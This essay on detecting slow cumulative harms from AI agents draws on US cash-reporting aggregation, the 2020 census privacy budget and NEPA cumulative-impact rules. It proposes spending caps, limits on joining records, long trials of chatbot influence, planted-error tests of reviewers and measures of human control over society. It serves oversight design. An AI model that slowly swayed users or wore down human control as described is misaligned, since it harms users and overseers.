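US banks must report customers who deposit or withdraw more than $10,000 in cash in a day, and since 1987 they have had to add up smaller transactions as well. Under the federal regulation *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, published in the eCFR, a bank must treat cash transactions across all its US branches as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person. By contrast, a monitor that keeps a separate total for each AI agent would miss overspending divided among ten of them.

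The government receives far more reports than investigators use. Financial institutions filed 20.5 million in fiscal year 2024, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025). GAO, Congress's auditor, found in *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) that law enforcement agencies had opened only about 5.4% of the 167 million reports from the previous ten years in the main government database. One cause is that the $10,000 limit has not changed since 1972. If it had kept up with inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and banks would have filed at least 90% fewer reports. ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025) describes a bill to raise the limit to $30,000, but lawmakers were still pressing for a higher limit in July 2026, according to Roland's *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (2026).

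An unopened report can still be useful, because investigators search the whole collection for a suspect's name. In GAO's survey, an estimated 91% of agencies considered the reports important to their investigations or prosecutions. However, 90% could instead have used the reports banks file when a transaction looks suspicious, and 64% could have done so about as efficiently.

Splitting up cash transactions to avoid a report is also a crime, and enforcement of that law showed that a suspicious total is a good reason to ask questions but poor proof of wrongdoing. In *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), TIGTA, the inspector general for the US tax service, examined 278 investigations in which the source of the money was known. In 91% of them, the owners had obtained it legally. Investigators had generally seized money because of the pattern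 of transactions, without first asking the owners about it. In 54 cases the owners, some of whom ran restaurants or petrol stations, gave reasonable explanations, but in most of these there was no sign that anyone had followed them up. The tax service changed its policy in 2014 and later invited about 1,800 owners to ask for their money back.

### The privacy budget of the 2020 census

The US Census Bureau has to publish detailed population figures while keeping each person's answers secret. For the 2020 census, it used differential privacy, which adds random noise to the figures, and set the total privacy-loss budget, ε, in stages. The first test releases used an ε of 4.0 for data on people and 0.5 for data on housing, according to the Census Bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021). The Census Bureau (2021)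 announced the final budget that June.

| Release | Total budget (ε) | Most that the figures could shift an observer's odds (e^ε) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First four test releases | 4.5 | 90 times |
| Test release, April 2021 | 12.2 | about 200,000 times |
| Final setting, June 2021 | 19.61 | about 330 million times |

The last column shows the worst case, and an observer would usually learn much less. But a guarantee that allows a 330-million-fold shift is very weak.

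The Bureau raised the budget after people who use the data asked for more accurate figures on small towns, tribal areas and racial groups. These users could see errors in the figures for places they knew, but the people whose answers the noise protected couldn't see how much protection they were losing. That probably helps explain why the budget only went up. *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown* (2022) also describes statistics that the Bureau excluded from the budget as a matter of policy, such as state population totals, which had to be exact.

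The noise reduced accuracy less than many users feared. In *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection*, Kenny, McCartan and colleagues (2023) found the results about as accurate as those of the older method, which swapped similar households between neighbourhoods. The errors were generally no larger than those from other causes, such as missing people in the count, but they could be large for places with few residents.

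In June 2026 the government abolished the method anyway. The Bureau may no longer add noise to any new statistical product under the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026). It must round or group its figures, or withhold them as a last resort. Brookings' *What's the noise?* (2026) explains that supporters find these methods more transparent and easier to understand. But with these methods, the Bureau protects people by publishing less. The Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products" (DAO 216-26)* (2026) warns that even county figures may be hard to publish in places like Kansas, where 33 counties have fewer than 4,000 people. John Abowd, formerly the Bureau's chief scientist, expects most political mapmakers to find the 2030 data unusable, according to NPR's *A Trump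 push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026). The 2020 figures will stay as they are, according to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026).

Anyone who sets a privacy budget for AI agents should expect similar pressure. Staff will notice every refusal, but residents won't notice what each answer reveals about them. If staff can raise the budget whenever it gets in their way, it will not protect residents for long.

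### Environmental effects that build up

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires US agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. From 1978, the rules under the Act also covered the combined effect of "individually minor but collectively significant actions" (Code of Federal Regulations, *§ 1508.7 Cumulative impact*, 2010). *History of the Cumulative Effects Analysis Requirement Under NEPA* (Schultz, 2012) finds that Congress had always meant such effects to be central to the analysis.

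Suppose each new project destroys 1% of what remains of a wetland. After 69 projects, half of it is gone, even though an accurate assessment of each project would show a loss of only 1%. According to official guidance from the Clinton White House archive, this kind of incremental change caused much of the unwanted damage that continued even after agencies began making better decisions about individual projects.

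The requirement did not last. A 2020 revision repealed the definition, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), and the government restored it in 2022. In May 2025 the Supreme Court ruled 8–0 that a board approving a railway in Utah didn't have to consider the effects of separate projects upstream and downstream, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*. The White House council that wrote the 1978 rules withdrew all its rules under the Act and made the withdrawal final in January 2026. A month later the Interior Department dropped its own requirement to analyse cumulative impacts, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations* (2026).

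Critics of the assessments could point to real delays and paperwork. According to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), the Supreme Court found that agencies afraid of lawsuits were taking increasingly long and writing ever longer statements. The benefit was less certain, because the Act requires agencies to consider effects but doesn't require any particular result. An agency could describe the shrinking wetland accurately and still approve the next project. Unless someone sets a limit on the total harm, measuring it takes a lot of work and may not prevent any of it.

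### A measure for each route

A measure against a slow harm needs a record suited to that harm, a limit, and someone with the authority to act when the recorded total reaches the limit.

| Route to harm | What to record | Who should act | Experience so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small steps that add up | Total cost to each budget or affected person, and the task behind each action | Whoever answers for that budget | Banks can keep such totals, but with a great deal of waste |
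| Combined information | Kinds of record joined about one person | A data protection officer | Budgets can work for statistics, with little evidence on everyday lookups |
| Influence over conversations | Beliefs, behaviour and wellbeing in randomly chosen groups | The developer, under a rule set in advance | Trials lasting weeks, few lasting months |
| Organisational drift | Unaided test scores and planted errors caught | Someone outside the team | Planted dangers revealed tired reviewers |
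| Loss of human influence | How far people can still overrule or replace AI | A public body with legal powers | Untested |

### Caps on totals and on joining records

The agent in the benefits office spends $4,500 a day. A cap of $20,000 a month would stop it on the fifth working day, and someone would then have to decide whether envelopes mattered more than emergency grants. The grants manager should make that decision, since the clerk who approves orders doesn't see what the money would otherwise have paid for. The cap should cover all spending from the same account, whichever agent or employee places the order.

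The office can cap the agent's scope as well as its spending, for example by letting it reorder an item only when stocks fall below a month's supply. To catch slow growth, the office should compare its spending with a fixed starting point, such as January, as well as with the previous week. The cap also needs a review date, or it may end up like the cash limit, which hasn't changed in more than fifty years.

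For lookups, the office could count the kinds of record that the agent combines about each resident, and require a written reason for a third kind. That would have stopped the agent at the third lookup. The number of queries is a poor measure, because a hundred queries about a hundred people could be harmless, while three about one person could reveal a refuge. Listing the dangerous combinations would be much harder than counting kinds of record, since 30 kinds can make 4,060 different sets of three.

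The rule must apply to every resident, because a list of people in hiding, or refusals reserved for them, would identify them. But this creates a lot of work, since many ordinary cases need three kinds of record. Caseworkers who have to justify the third one fifty times a day will soon paste in the same sentence each time. Some pairs of records would also reveal too much, so the office should also delete the agent's working notes when a task ends. That way, an inference it made for one caseworker isn't available to the next person who asks.

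### Following people for months

To find out whether a chatbot slowly changes its users, researchers have to compare people who differ only in the chatbot they use. They can randomly assign volunteers to two versions, such as a more and a less agreeable one, and measure the results over six months or longer. Comparing two versions is easier than comparing a chatbot with none, because people told not to use a chatbot will often use one anyway.

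The number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/d²

Here σ is the standard deviation of people's answers and d is the difference the researchers want to detect. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, detecting a 1-point shift takes:

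2 × 7.84 × 625/1 = 9,800 people in each group

The trial would need 19,600 people altogether. Its details can change that number a great deal:

| Change to the trial | People needed in each group |
| --- | --- |
| Detect a shift of half a point | 39,200 |
| Allow for 30% of people dropping out | 14,000 |
| Adjust for answers before the trial, if these correlate at 0.8 with answers afterwards | about 3,500 |
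| Detect a 1-point shift in a vulnerable tenth of users, without recruiting extra members of that tenth | 98,000 |

A university would struggle to run even the smallest of these trials, but a company with 100 million users would need fewer than 0.2% of them for the largest.

The researchers should name the outcomes before they start. If they test twenty unrelated outcomes and the chatbot affects none of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear significant. The company should also commit in advance to a response, because otherwise it can always find a reason to wait for another study. It might promise, for example, to withdraw a change if users score a point lower on a measure of their contact with friends.

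Developers often replace a model within months, so a trial's results may come too late for the model it tested. This is a serious weakness, but some features, such as memory and a tendency to agree, carry over from one model to the next. A company could test those features and keep a permanent group of volunteers instead of starting again with every release. Researchers have already run experiments lasting several weeks, which show that people will take part.

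No trial can detect a slant in the advice that a single finance minister receives. Her office could ask her to write down her view before she reads the AI's summary, and have a second adviser work from the original documents. Both practices would leave a record of when the AI changed her mind, but the record wouldn't show whether the change was justified.

### Testing the reviewers

An organisation can test its reviewers by planting errors. Airport security services do this by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans of luggage. Suppose the benefits office adds 20 wrong recommendations to the caseworker's files each month and removes them before they affect anyone. In January she catches nearly all of them. In June, when she reads one file in ten, she catches about two. The office knows how many errors it planted, so it can't mistake this drop for an improvement in the agent, as it could with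 a drop in corrections on real files. Anthropic tested paid reviewers in a similar way and found that they caught fewer dangers as a session went on.

This method is much weaker for rare disasters. To show with 95% confidence that a reviewer misses no more than 1% of dangerous actions, a power company would have to plant about 300 and see her catch them all, because a reviewer who misses 1% would still catch 299 in a row about 5% of the time (0.99^299 ≈ 0.05). At 20 a month, that would take 15 months. The planted actions would also resemble dangers the company already knew about, so a perfect score wouldn't prove that she could recognise a new one.

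Testing people without AI shows whether they are keeping their skills. Detecting a fall like the one in the Polish clinics, from 28% to 22%, takes about 810 unaided examinations before the change and another 810 after it. A single doctor might need years to do that many, so a clinic can detect a decline across its whole staff much sooner than in any one person. The benefits office can test its caseworkers more easily by giving them old files with known answers.

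Authority that the office has handed to an agent should lapse on a fixed date unless someone renews it. If Australia's Robodebt scheme had needed renewal every year, ministers would have had to decide whether to continue it in July 2016, before the online version began, and again in 2017 and 2018, when critics were already attacking it. They might have renewed it each time, so renewal should depend on recent test results and, for a scheme like Robodebt, on a legal opinion from someone outside the department.

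Outside audits can find problems that an organisation has reasons to ignore, but they are slow. TIGTA began its audit of cash seizures after complaints appeared in 2014 and published its results in 2017. The tax service had delayed the work by wrongly marking documents as secret grand jury material. It accepted five of the recommendations in full and one in part, and rejected three. An auditor of AI systems would need guaranteed access to the records and the right to publish.

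### Measuring human influence over society

Kulveit and colleagues proposed tracking figures such as AI's share of GDP. These mostly measure how much work AI does, but people could hand over a great deal of work and still be in charge. More direct measures of human control would be how often appeals against automated decisions succeed, how long a hospital or power grid can run without its AI systems, and how often governments adopt policies that voters want and AI companies oppose.

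Somebody has to be able to act on these figures. A country could let a public body halt further automation of a service until the service passes a test. For example, a city might have to show that its staff could decide urgent claims for two weeks without the agent before replacing more of its staff. The public body's staff should also be able to work without AI, because otherwise their warnings would depend on the systems they were judging.

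The precedents for such bodies are discouraging. Congress told the US Treasury to review the cash-reporting limits by January 2022, but GAO found in 2024 that the review was still unfinished. The Council on Environmental Quality lost its rules partly because they rested on a president's order from 1977. When President Trump revoked that order in 2025, the council concluded that it might have no authority to bind other agencies. A body meant to protect people's influence for decades would need its powers set in a law that no single leader could revoke.

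These measures would also need detailed public statistics. If people first lose influence in a few small towns, national averages won't show it. The ban on noise in census products may make slow harms harder to detect, because the Census Bureau expects its remaining methods to reduce detail most for small areas and groups.

### Watching histories can become surveillance

All of these measures depend on records, and keeping records about people can itself cause harm. To know when a customer's cash transactions total more than $10,000, a bank may first have to identify people making much smaller ones. GAO found that some banks record who makes every cash transaction, and that one large bank starts at $500. Most of that information never leads to a report. An office that logged every lookup about every resident would create a new file on each of them. A company that stored every conversation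 to look for slow persuasion would hold far more intimate records than the banks do.

Most of the routes can be covered with much less information. A spending cap requires one running total and no residents' names. A trial of influence can follow 20,000 people who have agreed to take part, without monitoring anyone else's conversations. To limit the joining of records, the office must know which resident a lookup concerned, but it can store only the kinds of record viewed, not their contents, and delete the entry when the case closes. Testing caseworkers is less intrusive than tracking their screens with software, and managers can report results by team instead of by individual.

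These replies don't work for information scattered across many organisations. To measure what a housing office, a school board and a data broker have together revealed about one family, someone would need a shared register of everyone's lookups. That register would be a better tool for finding people in hiding than any of the records it monitored. Restricting the collection or sale of the data is safer, although it also blocks harmless uses. A ban on buying location records, for instance, doesn't require anyone to keep a running total.

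### False alarms grow with scale

Suppose 10,000 offices each chart their agent's daily spending. The running sum described earlier raises a false alarm about once every 465 days, so about 22 offices would get one each day. If each office also charted lookups, complaints and overruled decisions, there would be several times as many false alarms, and staff would learn to dismiss them.

Raising the alarm threshold would make false alarms much rarer. If the offices raised it from 5 to 8 standard deviations, each would get a false alarm about once every 9,600 days, according to a standard approximation, and all 10,000 together would get about one a day. The average time to detect a lasting rise of one standard deviation would increase only from about 10 days to 16. Those six extra days matter little for a harm that builds up over a year, though they would matter a lot if the harm doubled every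 week.

How an office responds to alarms matters as much as how often they occur. It can tolerate many false alarms if each leads only to a phone call, but even a few are too many if they lead it to seize money or cut off a family's benefits. The tax service's mistake was to take the money before hearing the explanation.

### A total does not identify a culprit

A monthly total may show that something is wrong without showing which action to stop. Investigators have this problem with cash reports. One bank told GAO about reports that named more than 750 people, and officials told GAO that large combined reports could mix unrelated transactions and make the money hard to trace.

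Sometimes nobody needs to identify the harmful action. When the agent's orders reach the cap, the office can fill only the most useful of the waiting requests, without deciding which earlier boxes of envelopes caused the harm. Where many organisations share a limit, a regulator can divide it among them in advance, as fishing authorities do with quotas. Each boat then has its own limit, and a check on single catches needs only a running count to enforce it.

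When the cause is unclear, the office can run an experiment, sending half of the residents the agent's wording and half the old wording. If 80% of them normally claim, about 2,900 letters of each kind would be enough to detect a fall to 77%. The office sends that many in three and a half months. It still couldn't identify the 600 letters that made households give up, so it would have to write again to everyone who had received the agent's version and never claimed.
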